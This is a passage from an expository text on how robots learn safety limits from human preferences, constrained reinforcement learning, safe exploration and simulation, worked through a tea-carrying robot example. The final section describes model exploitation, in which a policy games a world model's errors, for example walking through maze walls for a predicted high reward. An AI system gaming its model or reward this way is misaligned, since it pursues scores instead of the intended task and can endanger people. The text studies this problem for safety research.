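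The PbCRL method adds a "dead zone" to training. Training normally pushes the cost of an unsafe motion toward values above zero, and a dead zone of 1 raises that threshold to 1. If an unsafe motion has a learned cost of 1, the standard formula gives a 73% chance that it is unsafe, so training raises the cost only moderately. The dead zone lowers that probability to 50%, so training raises the cost more. Over many steps, unsafe motions end up with higher costs than they would without the dead zone.

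Li and colleagues compared three ways of learning a cost on simulated robots that had to reach a goal, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. The figures are average true costs.

| Task | Limit | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in all three tasks, and in two of three further tasks where robots had to stay below a set speed. RLSF stayed well within the limits but got little done, earning a reward of 5.78 on the goal task, compared with 23.41 for PbCRL. Li and colleagues suspect that RLSF overestimated costs because it learned them from segments. Chirra and colleagues had avoided this bias on similar tasks by labelling each moment.

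A dead zone of 0.1 was too small to help much, and one of 2 made the robot too cautious. PbCRL's robot experiments took place only in simulation, where the researchers could compare each setting with the true cost function. The maker of a tea robot has no such function for frightening a child. The software can adjust the dead zone during training until it predicts as many unsafe motions as people report, but PbCRL assumes that these reports contain no mistakes.

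### Safety that many people share

Lin and Brown try to learn what is dangerous from ordinary comparisons, without asking about safety separately. They assume that people who want different things often dislike the same dangers. For example, one owner may want tea served quickly and another slowly, but neither wants it spilled on them.

The software first sorts the comparisons into groups that seem to reflect similar tastes, and learns a behaviour for each group. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these behaviours from moment to moment, and receives a reward only for doing the task. The robot should still stay safe, because every available behaviour already suits people who avoid the shared dangers.

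The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks, with labels generated from rewards they had written. They scaled safety costs so that a policy trained on the task alone had a cost of 1.00. The two versions of their method averaged 0.03 and 0.02, and earned more than 90% of the reward of a policy given the true safety rule. Adding a single learned reward to the task reward, with equal weight, gave a safety cost of 0.05 and only 82% of the reward earned with the true rule. The new method was also more robust when one group supplied ten times as much data as the rest.

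One version of the new method did worse in the Reach task than the averages suggest, with a cost of 0.166, about a sixth of that of the policy that ignored safety. Comparisons about safety alone did slightly better than the new method, with an average cost of 0.01 and no loss of reward. So a maker who can ask about safety directly has little reason to infer it from mixed preferences.

The approach depends on owners agreeing about what is dangerous. A manufacturer with thousands of robots could pool their owners' answers and would probably find a shared dislike of spilled tea. It would be less likely to find a rule about crawling babies if most of them have no baby at home.

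### The arm that carries a knife

In the experiments described so far, robots learned costs only in simulation. Merker and colleagues took a step towards a real kitchen with a Franka arm that carries a knife past a stove and a cat. Three features matter: the distance to the stove, the distance to the cat, and how directly the blade points at the cat. The software has to learn to ignore three distractors, the distances to a mug, a Lego brick and a Rubik's cube.

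In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu propose a way to detect which features a teacher's demonstrations have neglected. People handle a feature consistently when they attend to it, so if the distance to the cat varies widely between demonstrations, Merker and colleagues take this as a sign that the teacher did not teach that feature properly.

For the knife, the software sorts the six features into well-taught features, neglected features and distractors before it asks the owner anything. It identifies neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations. To identify distractors, it queries a language model ten times about whether each feature matters for the task and takes the majority answer. It then keeps the learned weights for the well-taught features, sets those for the distractors close to zero and, as it did with the coffee cup, discards what it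 had inferred about the neglected feature.

The software then focuses its questions on that feature. If the teacher overlooked the cat, the software might offer one path that passes close to it and another that stays well away.

The researchers made each of the three relevant features the neglected one in turn. The candidate motions came from a simulated kitchen where a box stood in for the cat. After ten comparisons, the arm physically carried out the highest-scoring motions. With the targeted method, it kept the knife away from both the cat and the stove and pointed the blade away from the cat, whichever feature had been neglected.

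Standard active learning did worse. After ten questions, the arm carried the knife much closer to the cat when the teaching had neglected distance to the cat, and passed closer to the stove when it had neglected distance to the stove. For the direction of the blade, even random questions worked about as well as targeted ones, because the candidate motions varied so much in blade direction that the software could learn something about it from almost any pair.

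This is encouraging evidence that well-chosen questions can reveal a neglected danger, but the task was fairly easy because the researchers had already listed the cat and the blade among the features. They also judged the real motions by eye. Even a sensible feature can be measured from the wrong point. The software measured distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass near the edge and still count as far away. A tea robot that measured clearance from the middle of a person's body could likewise pass too close to an outstretched hand.

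### Mistakes and inattention

People sometimes tap the wrong clip, and these mistakes affect strong dislikes more than mild tastes. Suppose an owner's true reward adds 5 points for each metre per second and subtracts 8 for a near miss. The robot would have to move 1.6 metres per second faster to make up for one near miss, which is more than its top walking speed.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. When two trips differ only in a near miss, the owner picks the safe one about 95% of the time instead of almost always. If a share e of the answers are wrong, the largest penalty that the Bradley-Terry model can infer from many such comparisons is

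ln((1 − e) / e)

If the owner mistakenly picks a different trip from the one they meant to 5% of the time (e = 0.05), the fitted weight on a near miss is at most about 2.9, however much the owner dislikes near misses. When one trip is faster by 0.4 metres per second, these mistakes lower the chance of picking it from 88% to 84%, so the fitted weight on speed falls only from 5 to about 4.2. The robot therefore treats a near miss as no worse than losing about 0.7 metres per second. It would accept one to speed up from 0.4 to 1.4 metres per second, though its owner never would.

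If the software allowed for a 5% error rate when fitting the model, penalties of 8 and 16 would again explain the answers about equally well, so the penalty's true size would remain unknown.

Lin and Brown found a similar imbalance when they randomly flipped some of their simulated labels. Safety got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, while performance on the task hardly changed. A robot maker who checked only whether the robot completed its task would probably miss the problem.

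Inattention has much the same effect. If owners overlook the near miss in one comparison out of five, and then pick at random because the trips otherwise look alike, they choose the safe trip 90% of the time and the fitted penalty is about 2.2. The effect is worse if the trip with the near miss is also faster, because an owner who overlooks the danger will choose that trip for its speed.

Telling people what to watch for helps. Merker and colleagues had 12 people compare simulated motions of an arm carrying coffee, with ten questions per task. Naming the neglected feature, such as the distance to the person, made the learned reward more accurate and lowered the participants' rated workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

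A person who attends only to distance shows which distance they prefer, but not how much speed they would give up for it. In some of the simulations, rewards learned with hints that named a neglected feature improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over everything else.

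## Exploring under safety constraints

An owner's comparisons leave the size of a safety penalty uncertain, so an engineer may prefer to set the limit directly, for instance by requiring the tea robot to stay at least 0.20 metres from everyone. The robot can then learn from comparisons how fast its owner likes the tea to arrive, while its sensors measure its distance from people. But it still has to learn which speeds keep it within the limit, and it may break the limit while learning.

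### Three promises about a limit

A maker could promise to limit the average harm the robot does. For the tea robot, the limit might be 0.1 contacts with people per trip, averaged over many trips. A stricter promise would set a limit that holds at every moment, such as never coming within 0.20 metres of anyone. With many methods, either kind of limit holds only after training. In a home, the maker would also have to promise that the limit holds while the robot is still learning.

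A limit of 0.1 contacts per trip, on average, lets the robot hit someone hard on one trip in ten, as long as it touches nobody on the other nine. If it makes four trips a day, carrying one mug each time, it could bump into people 146 times a year without exceeding the limit. Counting contacts also treats brushing someone's sleeve the same as knocking a mug into their lap.

A limit that applies at every moment rules out this kind of averaging. No maker can guarantee that a robot will always stay within the limit, because sensors make errors and people step backwards without looking. Makers therefore guarantee it with a stated probability, such as a 99.9% chance that the robot never breaks the limit during a trip.

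### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write down an average limit is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 textbook by the mathematician Eitan Altman. It has states (where the robot, the mug and the people are, and how they are moving), actions (the robot's commands) and probabilities for what follows each action. Every step brings a reward and a cost, and the engineer sets a cost budget d. The problem is then to

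maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_r(π) is its average total reward per trip and J_c(π) is its average total cost per trip. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a robot that earns reward for approaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint by subtracting any overspending from the reward:

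L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the multiplier, the same device that Dai and colleagues used to train their chatbot. Software alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (J_c(π) − d))

Suppose the tea robot has only two policies and earns 5 points for each metre per second of speed. The fast policy walks at 1.4 metres per second, earns 7 points and causes 0.5 contacts per trip. The slow policy walks at 0.8 metres per second, earns 4 points and causes 0.02 contacts per trip. With a limit of 0.1 contacts per trip and a step size of 1, the penalty per contact, λ, starts at zero and rises by 0.4 after each round of fast trips. The fast policy scores higher until λ passes 6.25, which takes 16 rounds. If the software needs ten trips per round to estimate the average contact rate, the robot makes 160 fast trips and bumps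 into people about 80 times before it slows down.

Slow trips cause fewer contacts than the limit allows, so λ falls by 0.08 a round until the fast policy scores higher again and the robot speeds up. The software settles into a cycle of one fast round followed by five slow ones. The robot then averages (0.5 + 5 × 0.02) / 6 = 0.1 contacts per trip, which is exactly the limit.

Real software usually changes a policy gradually instead of switching between two, but the early violations have the same cause: the multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded its safety limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual algorithms ensure safety only at convergence, when learning has settled down. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, point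 out that a robot that learns without a model of what its actions do cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

### Growing a safe set from a known safe speed

To stay within a safety limit from the first trial, the software needs some knowledge before it starts. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts with at least one safe setting and an assumption about how quickly safety can deteriorate as the setting changes. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, a treatment in which a bad setting can hurt the patient.

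The tea robot swings wider round corners when it walks faster, so its clearance shrinks as its speed rises. Here the safe set is the range of speeds at which clearance stays at or above the limit. SafeOpt works in a loop:

1. The engineer supplies one or more speeds that are already known to be safe.
2. The software fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every speed. The range is narrow near speeds the robot has tried and wide elsewhere.
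3. The software adds every speed that must also be safe, given the assumed rate of deterioration.
4. Within the safe set, it marks the speeds that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set.
5. The robot tries the marked speed with the widest range of uncertainty, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) gives the exact rule for step 3. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if, for some setting x already in it,

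lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

The lower bound is the bottom of the uncertainty range at x, h is the limit, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change.

Suppose the engineer knows that the robot keeps a clearance of at least 0.35 metres at 0.3 metres per second. The minimum allowed clearance is 0.20 metres, and the engineer assumes that clearance shrinks by at most 0.5 metres for each extra metre per second. The robot has 0.15 metres to spare, so it can go 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 metres per second faster, and the rule certifies speeds up to 0.6 metres per second. If the robot then tries 0.6 and finds a clearance of at least 0.30 metres, the rule certifies speeds up to 0.8. The table continues the example with invented measurements.

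| Speed tried (m/s) | Lower bound on clearance (m) | Fastest certified speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The robot takes smaller steps as it approaches the limit because it has less clearance. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt has reached its largest possible set when the rule has no more settings to add.

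If clearance actually shrinks by 1.0 metre for each extra metre per second, it could be 0.35 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.05 metres at 0.6 metres per second, a speed the rule has certified. The measurement would reveal the mistake only after the robot had carried hot tea within 5 centimetres of somebody. The robot would probably try that speed early, too. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies a version of SafeOpt to small drones, observes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set. An error in the assumed rate also does the most damage there.

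An engineer who assumed a rate of 1.0 from the start would have certified speeds only up to 0.45 metres per second. The higher assumption is safer, but if the true rate is 0.5, the robot will need more trips to reach the speeds its owner likes.

### Whether anyone can know the rate

Researchers disagree about how realistic SafeOpt's assumption of a known Lipschitz constant is. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls the constant a safety-critical setting that is typically unknown, but *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) takes it to be known in many cases. Both can be right, because whether the constant is known depends on the quantity being measured. A robot's distance to a wall can shrink by at most one metre for every metre it moves. The rate at which clearance shrinks with walking speed has no such geometric limit. It depends on the robot's balance, the floor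 and the weight of the mug, so the maker would have to measure it on many floors and add a safety margin.

The drone study did not have to choose a maximum rate of change, because it counted a setting as safe whenever the lower end of that setting's uncertainty range stayed above the limit. But the Gaussian process still needs an assumption about smoothness to produce that range. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that many common choices for this model already imply, with high probability, that the measured quantity has a maximum rate of change. It also extends SafeOpt to several constraints at once, so a tea robot could have one limit for clearance and another for the tilt of the mug.

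Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found a further gap between theory and practice. SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires uncertainty ranges wide enough to contain the true values with high probability. Calculating that width requires a bound on how complicated the unknown function can be, which is very hard to obtain. As far as the researchers knew, every implementation had used a rule of thumb instead and so lost the guarantee. Ranges calculated rigorously can be so wide that the robot never explores.

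Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety doesn't rely on the bound on complexity. In numerical experiments, it was safe and outperformed existing methods on several classes of function. But its safety still relies on the Lipschitz constant, and there is no other safeguard if an engineer gets that constant wrong.

SafeOpt also treats clearance at a given speed as a fixed quantity that the robot measures with some noise. But in a living room, the clearance at that speed changes when somebody moves a chair. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) presents a method for unknown surroundings where the same action can lead to different results.

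Even with a correct rate, SafeOpt may miss the best setting. Suppose the tea sloshes in time with the robot's steps and spills at speeds between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, but stays in the mug at 1.2. The safe set would stop growing at 0.9, so the robot would never try 1.2.

Despite these problems, SafeOpt suits the tea robot's two settings fairly well, but not a neural network with millions of weights, because the software would have to track which combinations of weights are safe.

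### Learning a whole policy within a limit

ActSafe applies the idea of a growing safe set to whole policies. It learns how the robot's body and surroundings respond to commands, and keeps a collection of models consistent with the data so far. A policy counts as safe only if its average cost stays within the budget under every one of these models.

Pessimistic exploration evaluates an uncertain option by its worst plausible outcome, while optimistic exploration uses the best. Suppose a robot must keep a clearance of at least 0.20 metres, and a trip at 0.8 metres per second might leave anything from 0.10 to 0.40 metres. An optimistic rule would allow this trip, but a pessimistic rule would forbid it. ActSafe uses pessimism to determine which policies are safe, then selects the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertain situations under the most favourable model. After a set number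 of episodes, it stops seeking uncertainty and maximises the reward.

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. It broke no safety limits in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average model did break the limits, which shows that the pessimism mattered. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less careful versions.

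For simulated robots that steer by camera, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. They let each robot collect data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because networks with random starting weights cannot predict danger. ActSafe then broke the safety limits much less than the methods it was compared with. The initial data made up less than 5% of the total, but a real robot taking ten steps a second would need five and a half hours to collect it. A manufacturer could do this in a padded laboratory, but not in a customer's home.

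Two newer methods, both from ETH Zurich, have learned on real hardware. Each drove a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy that they trained in a simulator or on old recordings. A new policy drives a car as long as the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost the cautious policy would add from there, stays below the budget. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10, the cost so far is 3 and the estimate is 6, the total is 9 and the new policy can continue. If the estimate rises to 8, the total is 11 and the new policy must hand over.

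The method, called SOOPER, tries out riskier behaviour in a world model, where each simulated trip ends when the cautious policy would take over. Training therefore favours routes that don't trigger a handover. Averaged over five repetitions on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the constraint throughout learning. In simulation, replacing the cautious policy with an emergency stop also kept the robot within its limit but slowed learning.

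Vignola and colleagues use several models of the car and require the policy to meet the limit in all of them. Suppose the limit is 15 and five models predict totals of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 22. A method that used the average, 9.4, would allow the trip, but this method forbids it because the fifth prediction is over the limit. The car explores only if following the policy with the highest reward wouldn't give the software enough information.

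Before learning began, the car drove for about seven minutes under a safe but suboptimal policy, collecting 25,000 measurements at 60 a second. It then learned over 75 episodes, in three repetitions. The researchers measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit that allowed minor contacts with the tyres. The average loss stayed within the limit, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training. The mathematical guarantee covers the version with Gaussian processes but not the neural networks that drove the car.

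These experiments are good evidence that a real machine can learn while staying within a safety limit on average. Neither team guarantees that the limit holds at every moment, and both name this as future work. Several models can also make the same mistake. If none of the data includes a toddler, all five networks may predict that the robot will pass one without incident.

Some engineers avoid learned safety estimates. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the robot with fixed geometric rules and describes the resulting safety as similar to that of constrained methods. Such rules are easy to check, but they cover only the dangers an engineer thought to describe.

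### An exoskeleton that tolerates bad gaits

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) worked with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that Wandercraft designed to let people with paralysis walk. They wanted to map how much each user liked every available gait, not just find the favourite. Three people without disabilities took part. One was an experienced user, one had some experience, and one had never worn the device.

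The gaits varied in four parameters: step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled from side to side and pitched forwards. With 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, this made 1,750 gaits. After trying each one, the user gave it an ordinal label, which places an option in one of several ordered categories:

- Very bad: the user felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it.
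- Bad: the user disliked it but did not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- Neutral: the user neither liked nor disliked it and would try it again.
- Good: the user liked it and would keep walking that way for a long time.

The gaits labeled "very bad" form the region of avoidance. These labels, like the safety labels in Safe RLHF, can show that two gaits are both unacceptable, which a comparison cannot. A choice among four labels can carry up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison. Users could also compare each gait with the previous one.

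The software picked the first gait at random, whereas SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe. For each later trial, it drew 500 gaits at random, discarded those it placed in the region of avoidance and chose the most informative of the rest. It measured information in the same way as the active learning method of Bıyık, who was one of the researchers. Each user walked with 30 gaits to train the software and then ten more to test its predictions, without being told of the change.

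A gait stayed on the list if

estimated liking + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

Here λ is a confidence parameter, unrelated to the Lagrangian multiplier. A positive value makes the estimate optimistic, and a negative value makes it pessimistic. Suppose the threshold is 0, and the software estimates a gait at −0.2 with an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 0.45 the sum is 0.25, so the user may have to try the gait. With λ = −0.45 the sum is −0.65, so the software discards the gait.

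Li, Tucker and colleagues give λ as 0.45 for the exoskeleton but −0.45 for many of their simulations, so one of the signs may be a misprint. Both values are lenient. If the software's errors follow a normal distribution, λ = 0.45 admits gaits with up to a 67% chance of being very bad, and λ = −0.45 lowers that limit to 33%. Keeping the chance below 1 in 1,000 would require a λ of about −3.1.

In simulation, lower values of λ led to fewer visits to the region of avoidance. With λ at −0.45, the software predicted preferences among the acceptable options about as well as it did with no restriction, and it predicted their labels slightly better.

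With the exoskeleton, most predicted labels were within one category of the user's label, although each user had tried less than 2% of the gaits. This standard is generous, because predicting "neutral" every time would meet it for every gait that was not very bad. It also accepts a prediction of "bad" for a gait the user found very bad, which is the mistake that matters most for safety. The researchers left out gaits they expected to be very bad, so the test provides little evidence of how well the software recognises them.

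All three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and pelvic roll most influenced the two experienced users' feedback, while pelvic pitch most influenced the beginner's. The study had only one beginner, so this difference could easily be personal rather than an effect of experience. Li, Tucker and colleagues also found the labels noisy, and say that firm conclusions would require tests with people who have paraplegia.

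Later studies have continued to ask wearers directly. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), five people walked on a treadmill and chose between two settings in each of 20 rounds. They rested for five minutes after every 15 minutes of walking, so that fatigue would not distort their choices. The researchers evaluated the assistance by its effect on metabolic rate, heart rate and muscle activity, which are all measures of effort. A setting that reduces effort could still make the wearer feel unsteady.

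*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) uses labels closer to ROIAL's. Ankle exoskeleton users judged whether the assistance was acceptable for continued walking, answering when they felt they had tried each setting for long enough. The paper also reports tests of an elbow exoskeleton under varying load and fatigue, since a setting may stop suiting the wearer as their arm tires.

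### When a bad trial is acceptable

ROIAL argues that methods like SafeOpt treat every unsafe action as a catastrophe, which makes them too cautious where people can tolerate an occasional bad trial. This argument was reasonable for the study because the person who felt a bad gait had agreed to the experiment, which served that person's own preferences. A very bad gait could still frighten or hurt the user, but the software chose only among gaits that the researchers had computed to be dynamically stable, which screened for one of the worst dangers, a fall.

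The argument for tolerating bad trials is weaker for the patients the exoskeleton is meant to help. Many people with paraplegia have reduced feeling in their legs, so they might give a good label to a gait that strains a joint or rubs the skin. The argument holds only if the person can notice the harm and report it before it becomes serious.

Optimism is defensible for the tea robot when the worst outcome is annoyance. A few trips that the owner finds too slow or too jerky are acceptable if they help the robot learn the owner's taste. The robot could also try faster speeds in an empty room with a mug of cold water, where a spill would only wet the floor. With hot tea and people nearby, one bad trial can burn and scar someone, possibly a guest who never agreed to take part. The pessimistic rule is right in that case, even if the robot takes longer to learn or never reaches the owner's favourite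 speed.

A maker can use a pessimistic rule to decide which speeds the robot may try near people, and an optimistic rule to choose among those speeds. The exoskeleton work on load and fatigue suggests that a label may hold only in the circumstances where the person gave it. For example, if an owner labels 0.6 metres per second as good while alone on the sofa, that label may not apply when a toddler is on the floor.

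## Training in simulation before moving in the home

In a simulator, the software can try even the speeds that a pessimistic rule forbids, without any risk of scalding someone with hot tea. The robot can then arrive in the home with most of its risky trials already done, provided the simulator was accurate in the ways that matter.

### Two kinds of simulator

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations for gravity, friction, collisions and the robot's joints. Engineers have to supply the shape, weight and surface of every object. A world model, such as the one 1X trained for NEO, learns from recordings instead, so nobody has to describe the room. But its predictions become unreliable in situations unlike those in the recordings.

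A policy can do all its trial and error in a physics simulator before a real robot moves, so mistakes during this training, such as scalding a guest, hurt no one. A world model first needs recordings from a real robot, but a careful person can steer the robot to collect them. The policy can then carry out the dangerous trials inside the model.

Engineers don't know in advance how slippery the floors in a particular home will be, so domain randomisation varies uncertain quantities like this from one simulated trial to the next. Suppose the friction coefficient of household floors, a measure of grip, mostly lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A policy trained only at 0.6 may slip at 0.35, whereas one trained on the whole range has to learn a gait that works across it. Wet tiles with a coefficient of 0.15 would still be outside that range.

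*MolmoB0T* (2026) presents MolmoBot, a household policy trained entirely in physics simulation. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations in about 94,000 simulated environments, and a network learned to imitate the demonstrations. The software randomised the lights, textures, friction, camera positions and objects' weight distribution, and added noise to the robot's movements.

MolmoBot succeeded in 64.1% of attempts, averaged over seven simulated tasks that involved picking up and placing objects. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials in a kitchen, a bedroom, a workroom and an office. The real tasks, such as putting a mug in a bowl, differed from the simulated ones, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. A leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded in 39.2% of the same real trials.

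Doors were much harder. A version of MolmoBot specialised for doors opened 77.7% of them in simulation, but a real robot opened a door in only two of nine trials. Hardware faults contributed to the failures. The robot also had trouble grasping the handles of two doors. Both handles were on the right, a position that was rare in the training data.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because it tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm. All five did better in simulation, but their ranking was the same in both. A maker could therefore use such a simulator to choose between two tea-carrying policies, but should not trust its estimate of how often either one fails.

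The results also depend on what the robot handles. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy trained only in simulation had an average success rate of 25% across four tasks on a real arm. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at pouring from a scoop into a bowl and one of ten at hanging up a mug. MolmoBot was limited to rigid and hinged objects because its software can simulate these accurately, so it excludes liquids such as tea.

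Simulation can reduce how much real practice a robot needs. For deformable household objects, *LeHome* (2026) reports about 15% success after training on ten real demonstrations and about 50% after adding simulated ones. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 66.7% of the time in the real world, compared with 46.7% when trained on 100 real ones.

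These figures measure task success, not safety. In MolmoBot's real trials, a high-speed collision and leaving a banana on the table both counted as failures. A robot that fails by standing still is much safer than one that fails by hitting somebody, but the two could have the same success rate.

### Asking people about imagined accidents

A physics simulator also can't supply the owner's preferences. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, in which a world model generates imagined behaviour, a person labels each moment good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels. The software then generates new behaviour for the person to label.

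ReQueST looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- Behaviour whose reward is uncertain, because several reward models disagree about it.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal that the reward model is overrating something bad.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The search for high rewards would have helped with the tea robot whose reward model favoured faster and faster trips. The software would have shown the owner a simulated trip past the sofa at 1.4 metres per second, and the owner could have marked it unsafe before any real robot tried it.

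Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the reward model detected every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. Agents trained by the older methods failed 75% of the time. But the world model had learned from recordings of random behaviour, which would be dangerous to collect with a real robot.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random behaviour and simulated users with people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, and the world model learned from their recordings. Contractors spent another 10 person-hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

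The finished agent used model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first part of the plan and then planning again. It simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, picked the one with the highest predicted reward and carried out its first 50 steps.

Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, which fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were mistakes that contractors made while recording, and Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent them. When they repeated the training without the recordings that contained falls, the agent was about as safe as before. It collected two apples on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three.

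So the main risk moves to the person who makes the recordings. That person could steer the tea robot with cold water in the mug. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that some accidents give little visible warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor looks safe until its gripper opens. They suggest recording falls of plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalizes to porcelain. They left tests on real robots to future work.

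### Driving inside the world model

ReQueST is slow because the software has to search for informative behaviour. In a car-racing game, computing one imagined clip took more than three minutes, so a user who labelled 75 clips had to wait about 242 minutes in total. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, avoid this search by letting the user control the imagined car. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

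1. A world model learns from recordings of real behaviour, which should include past failures or staged ones.
2. The user drives inside the world model for a few minutes and visits unsafe situations on purpose.
3. The software shows the user pairs of short clips from these drives. The user marks each clip safe or unsafe and, if both are safe, picks the better one or calls them equal. A reward model learns from the answers.
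4. The agent acts in the real environment by model predictive control, using the world model and the reward model.

The safety answers serve as justifications, or reasons for a preference. If only one clip is safe, the software records a preference for it with a label of 1. If both are safe and the user likes one better, the label is only 0.75. Training treats each label as the probability to match. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of

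ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

A label of 1 has no such ceiling, so the gap between safe and unsafe clips keeps growing, and so does the fitted penalty for a near miss that the owner never picks. The software therefore learns to penalize danger strongly and reward speed mildly, even if the owner was equally consistent about both.

Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that justifications make the reward model prioritise safety, in the sense that safety answers influence it more during training. The proof does not establish a hard limit. The basic version also treats two unsafe clips as equally bad, however much the harm differs.

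In the main experiment, driving on grass counted as unsafe. The researchers recorded 600 drives in the game to train the world model. The user then spent five minutes driving ten imagined episodes and about 66 minutes answering 500 questions. The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons. It scored fewer points than the best of those cars.

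An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training, and DROPJ's agent spent none. That count excludes the times the researchers deliberately drove onto the grass while making the recordings, to represent past failures. With a real robot, somebody would have to stage such failures safely or wait for them to happen by accident.

The method tolerated wrong answers about preferences much better than wrong answers about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers to questions where both clips were safe, the car still stayed on the road almost all the time. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the method worked at error rates up to about 10% but failed above 15%. A second person answered the same questions and disagreed with the first on about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both answered. But both people skipped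 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the world model had produced impossible images.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, each with its own justification and weight. The user had to answer 1,500 questions, which would take nearly four hours at the measured nine seconds each. The weights also interacted. When the researchers lowered the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.75, the car hit other cars more often, and some of these collisions knocked it into potholes. A home has far more than three kinds of hazard, and they interact too. For example, a robot that swerves around the cat may bump into the bookcase.

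The evidence for DROPJ comes only from this game, in which the user steers with arrow keys and sees the car from above. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a robot moving around a laboratory as a natural next step. Carrying tea would be harder to rehearse because the user would have to control the robot's arm as well as its path.

### Policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes

A policy trained in a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) call this model exploitation in *RENEW*, and give the example of an agent that crosses a maze by walking through its walls. The model predicts a high reward, but the plan fails in a real maze. They describe exploitation as essentially unavoidable when a model is imperfect, citing their own earlier work.

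Even rare errors can cause trouble because planning software searches for the highest score. Suppose the tea robot imagines 128 plans before each move, as Rahtz and colleagues' agent did. Suppose also that, for 1% of plans, the world model wrongly predicts that a very fast trip will spill nothing. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 128 plans contains one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

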